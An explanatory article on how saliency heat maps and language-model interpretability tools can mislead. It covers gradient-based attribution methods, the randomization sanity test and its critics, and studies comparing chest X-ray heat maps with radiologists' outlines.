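# What medical imaging's experience with saliency maps teaches interpretability for language models

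## Heat maps, probes and three ways an explanation can fail

Interpretability research tries to establish how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Radiologists encountered it early through saliency maps, or heat maps, which are laid over an input image to mark the regions that some method scores as important to the model's output. Heat maps are popular partly because anyone can read them without knowing the mathematics. Since about 2018, researchers have been testing whether heat maps deserve the trust people put in them. Researchers who study language models, the systems that write text in chatbots and software agents, mostly use other tools. They train small classifiers on a model's internal numbers, break those numbers down into labelled parts, or overwrite some of them and observe the output. These tools can mislead in some of the same ways as heat maps.

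Suppose a neural network classifier receives a chest X-ray and returns a high probability of pneumonia, and a heat map shows a red patch over the lower part of one lung. *CheXNet* (2017), which presented a well-known classifier for this task, included heat maps like this one. What can the radiologist conclude from the patch?

A heat map on a chest X-ray shows a radiologist less than it seems to. *CheXNet* describes its heat maps as showing "the areas of the image most indicative of the disease" and, in the same passage, "the most salient features used in classifying the image". The first description is about the patient and the second is about the network, which can get X-rays right for reasons that have nothing to do with disease. So a highlighted patch does not establish that there is an infection under it, or that the network would have answered differently had that part of the lung been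 clear. The evidence may not even lie under the patch, because each cell in a network's last layers draws on a wide area of the image. Strictly, the radiologist knows only that a certain calculation gave a high number there. In practice people read more into it. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* explained that the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw".

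Whether anyone can see what the network "saw" depends on the calculation, and there are several.

### The arithmetic behind a heat map

Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is one pixel, and $S_c(x)$ is the score that the network gives to class $c$, such as pneumonia. We use the raw score, before the last step turns scores into probabilities, because the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

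The simplest map is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to image networks:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The argument starts from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters to the score. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The saliency map shows the absolute values of these weights, using the largest value across the colour channels for colour images. It shows which pixels would move the score most if they changed very slightly, which is not the same as showing which pixels produced the score.

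Gradient times input gets closer to the second question:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model it gives each pixel's exact contribution, $w_i x_i$. However, a pixel with the value zero always scores zero, so the map can never highlight it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background, which no map of this type can highlight if black is zero. Air that has escaped into the space around a lung also shows up dark on an X-ray, so with that coding the method dims the region a doctor would want to see.

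Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness, which a one-variable example shows well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU is the standard switch in these networks: it passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both maps above give $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy is to choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", usually a black image, and to add up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

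$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0, and the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The attribution is therefore $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions always sum to the total change in output, $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

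Two attribution methods can agree on the total and divide it differently. (An attribution is a score for each part of an input, or each component of a model, that measures how much it contributed to an output.) Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the inputs are $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Shapley values, a rival method from game theory that averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective". The result also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero at every black pixel, so the black ball again disappears from the heat map. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the whole family of methods and conclude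 that none is free of assumptions. They want anyone who publishes a heat map to publish its assumptions too.

Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient itself. To compute an ordinary gradient, a computer works backwards from the score through every layer, and at each ReLU it blocks the signal wherever the unit was switched off on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is negative:

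$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, $f^l$ is the activation at the unit, and each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the signals 2, −3 and 1 arrive at three units, of which only the third was off, the ordinary rule passes back 2, −3, 0 and the guided rule passes back 2, 0, 0. The guided rule removes everything that counted against the class at that point. The pictures are crisp, but as the inventors note, the result is no longer a true gradient, so the linear-approximation argument no longer applies.

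SmoothGrad leaves the gradient alone and averages it over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $g_j$ added:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_{\text{grad}}(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that gradients can vary sharply between images that look identical to a person, and that averaging them would remove the speckle. Sarpong and Commey explain that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, provided one averages the signed values rather than their absolute values. A SmoothGrad picture therefore describes the smoothed version, which may or may not be close enough to the original classifier.

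Grad-CAM, the method that medical papers reach for most readily, does not go back to the pixels at all. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$, use the averages as weights, sum the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

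$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. With two 2-by-2 feature maps and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the sum is

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{bmatrix} - 0.25\begin{bmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}0&-0.5\\0&1.5\end{bmatrix}$$

and after the last step only the lower right cell lights up. The three dark cells are dark for different reasons. In the lower left nothing was present. In the upper left, evidence for the class and evidence against it cancelled out. In the upper right there was only evidence against, and the final step deleted it. Selvaraju and colleagues delete negatives because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, which is sensible when the question is where the cat is. A radiologist weighing up pneumonia might well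 want to see what counted against it.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight a cell that had no local effect on the score. Suppose the weight of 0.5 came from gradients of 2 in the upper left cell and 0 in the other three. The large activation of 3 in the lower right then had no local effect, but Grad-CAM still highlights it. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of averaging. If the second map's gradients are −0.25 throughout, HiResCAM highlights only the upper left cell, in the opposite corner. The two methods agree when every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. This happens in networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages straight into the output, as class activation mapping (Grad-CAM's predecessor, and the method in *CheXNet*) requires. In other designs, averaging the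 gradients can move the highlighted patch.

Grad-CAM is also coarse. In the original paper's networks, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The red patch has smooth edges because the grid is enlarged to fit the image. Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, but it also inherits that method's problems.

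### Tools for language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites every list, partly with information from other tokens. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. The model then outputs a score for every possible next token. That score can serve as $S_c$ in the formulas above, so some of the image methods carry over directly.

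A language model computes attention weights every time it runs, so they need no separate calculation. In each layer, they set how much information each token takes from each of the others, and shading a sentence by these weights produces something much like a heat map. A large weight shows that information could pass from one word to another, but not what that information was or whether later layers used it.

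A token attribution is a score for how much a token contributed to a particular output. One way to compute these scores is Integrated Gradients, with a list of zeros as the baseline instead of the black image used in vision. Another is to delete tokens one at a time and record how the output changes.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. It labels each input, and researchers measure its accuracy over many inputs. High accuracy means the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

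With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A person or another model usually writes a short description (such as "legal language") of each dictionary entry, or latent, based on the texts where it is active. The result is a list of labelled latents and their strengths.

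In activation patching, researchers intervene in the model. They run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy some activations from the Italy run into the France run, and check whether the answer switches from Paris to Rome. After repeating this across the model's parts, they can propose a circuit, a subset of components thought to carry out a particular behaviour.

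### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued for this distinction in 2020, and work on language models still relies on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a reason why the distinction matters more for language models than for other models: they produce fluent, persuasive explanations of their own, which can hide that an answer rested on a spurious correlation.

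Either property can occur without the other. A red patch over an inflamed lung is plausible even if the network relied on something else. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, using systems in which one model turns activations into text and another rebuilds the activations from that text. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which every word stands for some internal direction. The text would then map the activations perfectly but be unreadable to people.

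Plausibility is the easier one to measure, because researchers can ask people. For *PulmoX-Net*, a paper that presents a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated 100 of the classifier's Grad-CAM maps for plausibility on a five-point scale. All 100 came from X-rays that the classifier had got right, so the ratings don't cover the maps it produces when it is wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an equivalent test for text, which compares the words a method highlights with the words human annotators chose to justify the label.

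Faithfulness has no such direct test, since nobody has an independent record of the model's reasons to compare with. One common substitute, covered in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), is to remove the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a serious objection to the image version of this test. Altering many pixels makes an unnatural picture, so the score may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like it. They therefore gave up on empirical tests and argued from axioms. Most later researchers have kept the tests despite this imperfection, so different tests can give different results for the same explanation. It seems best to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* does following Jacovi and Goldberg, and to require only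 that any check be one the explanation could have failed.

### Three failures

The worst failure for an explanation is having no connection with what the model learned. An edge detector, software that traces sharp changes in brightness, would outline the ribs and heart on any chest X-ray without using a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this comparison to motivate the randomization test, which replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, or trains a fresh model on shuffled labels, and then computes the explanation again. If the explanation stays much the same, it wasn't showing anything the model learned from the real labels. Grad-CAM passed the first of these tests, contrary to what many summaries imply, but they are a low bar. In the worked example above, random weights would change the gradients and therefore the map, but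 the map could still light the wrong corner. Language-model tools need a similar check against a random baseline, the result a method gives when the model, or part of the method, is random. If a probe does just as well on an untrained network, its accuracy on the trained one is no evidence of anything the model learned.

An explanation can depend on the model and still miss the cue the model uses or report one it does not use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates what a model predicts from how it gets there, and ordinary training does not control the how. A car classifier may rely on the road in the background. An X-ray classifier may rely on a tag that identifies the hospital, if one hospital sends in more pneumonia patients than the others. Such cues are called shortcuts, and they predict the label in the training data but have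 no proper connection to the task.

If a network relies on a tag on the X-ray and the heat map highlights that tag, the network is flawed but the explanation is correct. It is more dangerous when the network relies on the tag but the heat map highlights the lung, because the picture then reassures everyone. Nobody can distinguish this case from a sound network with a sound explanation by looking at the picture alone. The highlighted location can also be ambiguous, since a patch over the lower lung is equally consistent with an infection there and a tube crossing it. Probes raise the same doubt, as one trained to detect true statements may be responding to the word "not" instead. The cleanest test is to plant a flaw by deliberately training a shortcut or hidden behaviour into a model, so that researchers know the right answer before anyone looks for it.

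Even a faithful explanation can fail if it persuades readers without helping them catch the model's errors. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 X-rays and wrong on 20. Without heat maps, a radiologist accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones. With heat maps, the radiologist trusts the classifier more, accepting 78 of the right answers but rejecting only 2 of the wrong ones. The radiologist makes 80 correct decisions both times, so neither overall accuracy nor a survey of the radiologist's confidence would reveal that the number of errors caught fell from 10 to 2. To detect this, a study has to include cases where the model is wrong and count them separately. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a related test for language models, which checks whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs.

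## Testing saliency methods on networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the randomization test in 2018 to rule out saliency methods that can't help find a network's mistakes. Other researchers have since argued over how much the 2018 results prove.

### The original experiments

In the main experiment, called cascading randomization, the researchers replaced trained weights with random values one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the whole network was random. Their largest network was Inception v3, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Randomizing it block by block took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others as trained, to see which layers each kind of map depended on. For comparison, they used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on handwritten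 digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

In a separate experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes instead of randomizing the weights, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled a 2. They then trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing.

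Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how closely two maps match. Two were versions of Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. One version kept the signs of the scores, and the other used absolute values. The third measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compared the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

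Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Their maps did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. The researchers also tried Guided Backpropagation on a medical network, an Inception v4 model trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random one. When a network was trained on digits with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

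Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both kinds of test. Grad-CAM's maps became more fragmented when the labels were random. Its pass was less clear by SSIM, however, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs, which can be similar by SSIM even when they lie in different places.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still produced maps in which a person could make out the bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge measure also stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking at the maps would conclude that little had changed, although they no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the class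 and which counted against it.

### Why the outline survives

A linear model with two pixels shows how this happens. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and take an image whose first pixel is black, $x = (0, 1)$. Suppose training gave the weights $(3, 2)$ and randomization replaces them with $(0.5, -1)$.

| Map | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | (0.5, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (0, −1) |
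| Gradient times input, absolute values scaled to a maximum of 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The gradient is the list of weights, so it changes completely, and a different pixel now has the larger absolute score. Gradient times input gives the black pixel zero whatever the weights are. Taking absolute values and rescaling the map for display makes the trained and random versions identical, and both show the input. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers as gradient times input here, because a linear model's gradient is constant along the path.

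The same arithmetic explains why the measures differ. The signed agreement between the two maps depends on the products $x_i^2 w_i \tilde{w}_i$, where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the random weight. Since $\tilde{w}_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive, the products cancel when there are many pixels, and the correlation is about zero. Taking absolute values turns each product into $x_i^2 |w_i||\tilde{w}_i|$. These products can't cancel, and they are largest where the image is brightest. Rank correlation, which replaces raw scores with ranks, behaves in much the same way.

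Adebayo and colleagues multiplied real images by random numbers in place of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially in pictures that are mostly zeros, such as white digits on black. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example in which gradient times input still produces a recognizable 3 for a network trained on random labels, and a modified version of the method removes the digit.

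A different mechanism can produce outlines even without multiplying by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d} a_{p+d}\, w_d$$

where $d$ runs over the nine positions in the filter, counted from its centre, and each $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that place in the image is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly grey area, the nine neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. Where light meets dark, some are on and others off, and the value changes. The map therefore traces the edges in the image even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

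This is why they compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, which looked strikingly similar to several of the maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed, came closest to it by SSIM. The researchers also cite Weili Nie and colleagues, who found in a theoretical analysis that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. An object's edges often coincide with what people expect a classifier to use, so it is easy to mistake an outline of a bird for the network's reason for answering "bird".

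### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit for the same reason. The two maps could therefore match even if the saliency method is perfectly sensitive to the model. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the middle, may cause the same problem.

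In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps across several tasks. If $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. The original test corresponds to using only the natural task for each dataset.

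They then built tasks where the right answer differs from the object in the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both. The method also did well on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The map for the trained network concentrated on the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both pictures.

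So Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, and calling it "independent of the model" is too strong. But the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and Yona and Greenfeld's criterion is lenient, because a method will usually pass if the maps clearly differ on one task. They concede that the test may then be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their argument also leaves a practical problem with ordinary images. If the maps from a good network and a random one are indistinguishable on bone X-rays, a radiologist can't use them to tell the networks apart, whether the cause is the method or the task. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, interprets a failure as a fact about only one combination of method, network and task.

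Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between the results of randomization and those of a second test. In the second test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A larger fall suggests that the saliency map had found regions the network was using. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but it does worse than all three under randomization.

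Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. For two map patches $A$ and $B$, one of the factors in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated static, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, the factor is about 0.005, and the test counts such a low similarity as an excellent result. Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, in which noise scored near zero on every measure, illustrates the problem. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be speckle.

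Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing layers from the top down. Until the last steps, the lower layers are still trained. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph of a fish, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. If random weights multiply them all and the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is only about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it to the next one, much of the signal bypasses the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its outputs stayed strongly correlated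 with the originals, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading.

This objection is strong for partly randomized networks. But by the end of the original cascade every weight was random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps still hadn't changed. Trained lower layers can't explain that result, though Yona and Greenfeld's objection might.

The blurring test also has weaknesses, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. It feeds the network unnatural images, and the result depends on how one alters them. Guided Backpropagation also does well on other tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) scored saliency methods on how much of the attribution falls on the labelled object in a photograph. Guided Backpropagation reached 0.632, compared with 0.554 for Integrated Gradients and 0.425 for random scores. But a method that merely traced outlines might also score well on photographs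 dominated by one object, so this result doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation does more than that.

### Repairing the test

One simple remedy is to compare signed scores. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly showed in 2018 that Integrated Gradients then passes the cascade, as the two-pixel example suggests. Another is to randomize every layer before comparing the maps, or to randomize from the bottom up, which avoids the problem of trained lower layers.

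*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two further repairs. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing. As expected, gradient methods looked worse after this, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Using more than 50 copies made little further difference. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains roughly a tenth of the gap.

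Their second repair drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's pixel scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread out. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat{e}$ the map for the random one. A map of four pixels, three dark and one bright, has an entropy of 0.56. If randomization leaves two dark and two bright, the entropy rises to 0.69 and $q$ is about 0.23, which counts as a pass. But a histogram contains no information about position. If the bright pixel only moves to another corner, $q$ is zero, although that change would matter most to a radiologist.

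Hedström and colleagues ran this version on ten saliency methods, using two ImageNet networks and two smaller ones. No method was best on all the tasks, and none came close to the score that a map from a fully random network should ideally reach. They conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms. That conclusion depends on entropy being the right measure, but the lack of a single best method fits Yona and Greenfeld's finding that results depend on the task.

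These critics object to using the scores to rank methods, but none disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues would keep the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization has any effect. Adebayo and colleagues had also presented it as a check to run before using a method, not as a final verdict.

A map meant to reveal what a network learned must pass this test, but passing is far from sufficient. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and display the resulting static as a heat map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, so the program would get an almost perfect score on every version of the test that measures similarity, even though the picture is useless. Grad-CAM's pass is therefore not enough to show that its maps reveal what a network learned.

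### The test in 2026

Researchers still run the test, often with several measures at once. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, applied it to a small medical image classifier that produces its own heat map while it computes its answer. Angelakis randomized all the weights at once and compared the maps from before and after on 28 images from MedMNIST, a group of standardized medical datasets that range from blood cells to chest X-rays. The comparison used cosine similarity and top-10% overlap. Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector, or list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-scoring 10% of patches that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated maps.

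| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to this network | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

The classifier's own map barely changed by cosine similarity, but almost nothing of the original survived by the other two measures. Both can be true because cosine similarity can stay high when a map's peak moves. For example, four-cell maps with scores (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.986, though their peaks are at opposite ends. All the scores are positive and nearly equal, so the two lists, treated as vectors, point in almost the same direction wherever the peak lies. Angelakis draws the same lesson about smooth maps. Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces influence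 through the network's attention layers, did very well when Angelakis removed the patches it ranked highest, but Angelakis treats it with caution because its cosine similarity was 1.000.

Angelakis also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures in the study, the fourth of which measures how far apart two maps are as probability distributions. But in the overlap column, Integrated Gradients kept more of its top patches than any other method in the table, which suggests it was less sensitive. With only 28 images, ranking the methods on either column would be unwise.

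*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines where the information gets lost. It treats methods that work backwards from the output as tracing many weighted paths through the network and adding them up to form a map. Under cascading randomization, the distribution of paths soon differed from the original about as much as in a fully random network. Some of the maps still kept part of their structure, with a rank correlation of 0.454 for one method even when every weight was random. So the calculation behind a map can depend heavily on what the network learned, even when the map doesn't show much of that dependence. This finding could help people who design saliency methods, but it is less useful to a doctor, who sees only the map.

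Angelakis could not test whether any of the maps highlighted the right part of an image because the MedMNIST files include diagnoses but no outlines of disease. A randomization test doesn't require outlines because it only compares one map with another.

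## Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

Some X-ray collections include outlines radiologists drew around the disease, so researchers can check whether heat maps highlight the same areas. Two large studies did this, and both found that the maps matched the outlines poorly. The reason is harder to determine, because a map can miss the disease either when the saliency method is faulty or when the network relied on something else.

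### Eight methods against one average mask

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a map locates the disease, whether it changes when the network's weights are randomized, and whether it stays similar when the network is retrained or a network of a different design is used. The tests used two public datasets, one with 10,675 X-rays and outlines of pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around a lung), and the other with 14,863 X-rays and boxes drawn around pneumonia.

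The eight saliency methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into small regions and builds its map from those with the highest Integrated Gradients scores.

The researchers scored each map as a pixel-by-pixel guess about where the disease was. At any cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is roughly the share of the image inside the outline.

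The study also compared the heat maps with two baselines. The high baseline was a network trained directly on the outlines, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The low baseline was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, used as the same map for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
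| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable from the mask, and the other four methods were worse. On pneumonia, all seven other methods were worse. XRAI was also the only method to beat the mask when the researchers measured the area under the ROC curve instead, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

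The average mask is the same for every X-ray, so it contains no information about the individual patient. It only records where the disease tends to appear, which a radiologist already knows. On pneumonia, the average mask would score higher than 0.4, so a score of 0.4 is not good evidence that a heat map has located the infection.

The maps may still contain some information about the patient. The average mask was built from human outlines, which the classifiers never saw, and a map could follow the disease from one patient to the next but still score poorly because it was coarse or speckled. Neither point easily explains the results from random networks, though. On pneumonia, training the network did not measurably improve the maps for half the methods. SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients matched the boxes better when the network was random than when it was trained, and training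 made no significant difference for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

### Randomized and retrained networks

For the randomization test, Arun and colleagues randomized Inception v3 from the top layer down, as Adebayo and colleagues had in 2018, and compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM). Each method's pass mark was the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of its maps for the trained network, because they reasoned that randomizing the network should change a map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray does. The table gives the SSIM between the original maps and those from the fully randomized network, with the pass mark in brackets. A method passes if its SSIM is below the mark.

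| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | 0.173 (0.200) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | 0.253 (0.315) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | 0.230 (0.212) |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | 0.324 (0.600) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | 0.369 (0.542) |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | 0.723 (0.646) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | 0.234 (0.299) |
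| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | 0.494 (0.564) |

Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, while XRAI, which located disease best, failed on both. Guided Backpropagation also passed, although it had been the best-known failure in 2018.

Most of that contradiction comes from the pass mark, which the 2018 study didn't have. Adebayo and colleagues looked at the whole sequence of randomized layers, while Arun and colleagues (Adebayo was one of them) counted only the result at the end. Guided Backpropagation's similarity stayed above the mark until the last layer, and on pneumothorax it finished only 0.004 below. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by 0.005. Arun and colleagues also compared signed scores, which tends to make maps look less similar. Although Guided Backpropagation passed, they describe its late drop in similarity as a limitation of the method.

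The pass mark is higher, and so easier to stay under, for a method whose maps look much the same for every patient. This is how smoothed Integrated Gradients passed on pneumonia with a similarity of 0.324 while Integrated Gradients failed with 0.230. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier short paper by the same team on the pneumonia data, used rank correlation and overlap with the boxes instead. By those measures, the maps from plain gradients and smoothed Integrated Gradients did not change significantly under randomization, although both methods passed in the later paper. Grad-CAM's maps changed the most in the earlier paper, so its pass doesn't depend on the pass mark in the same way.

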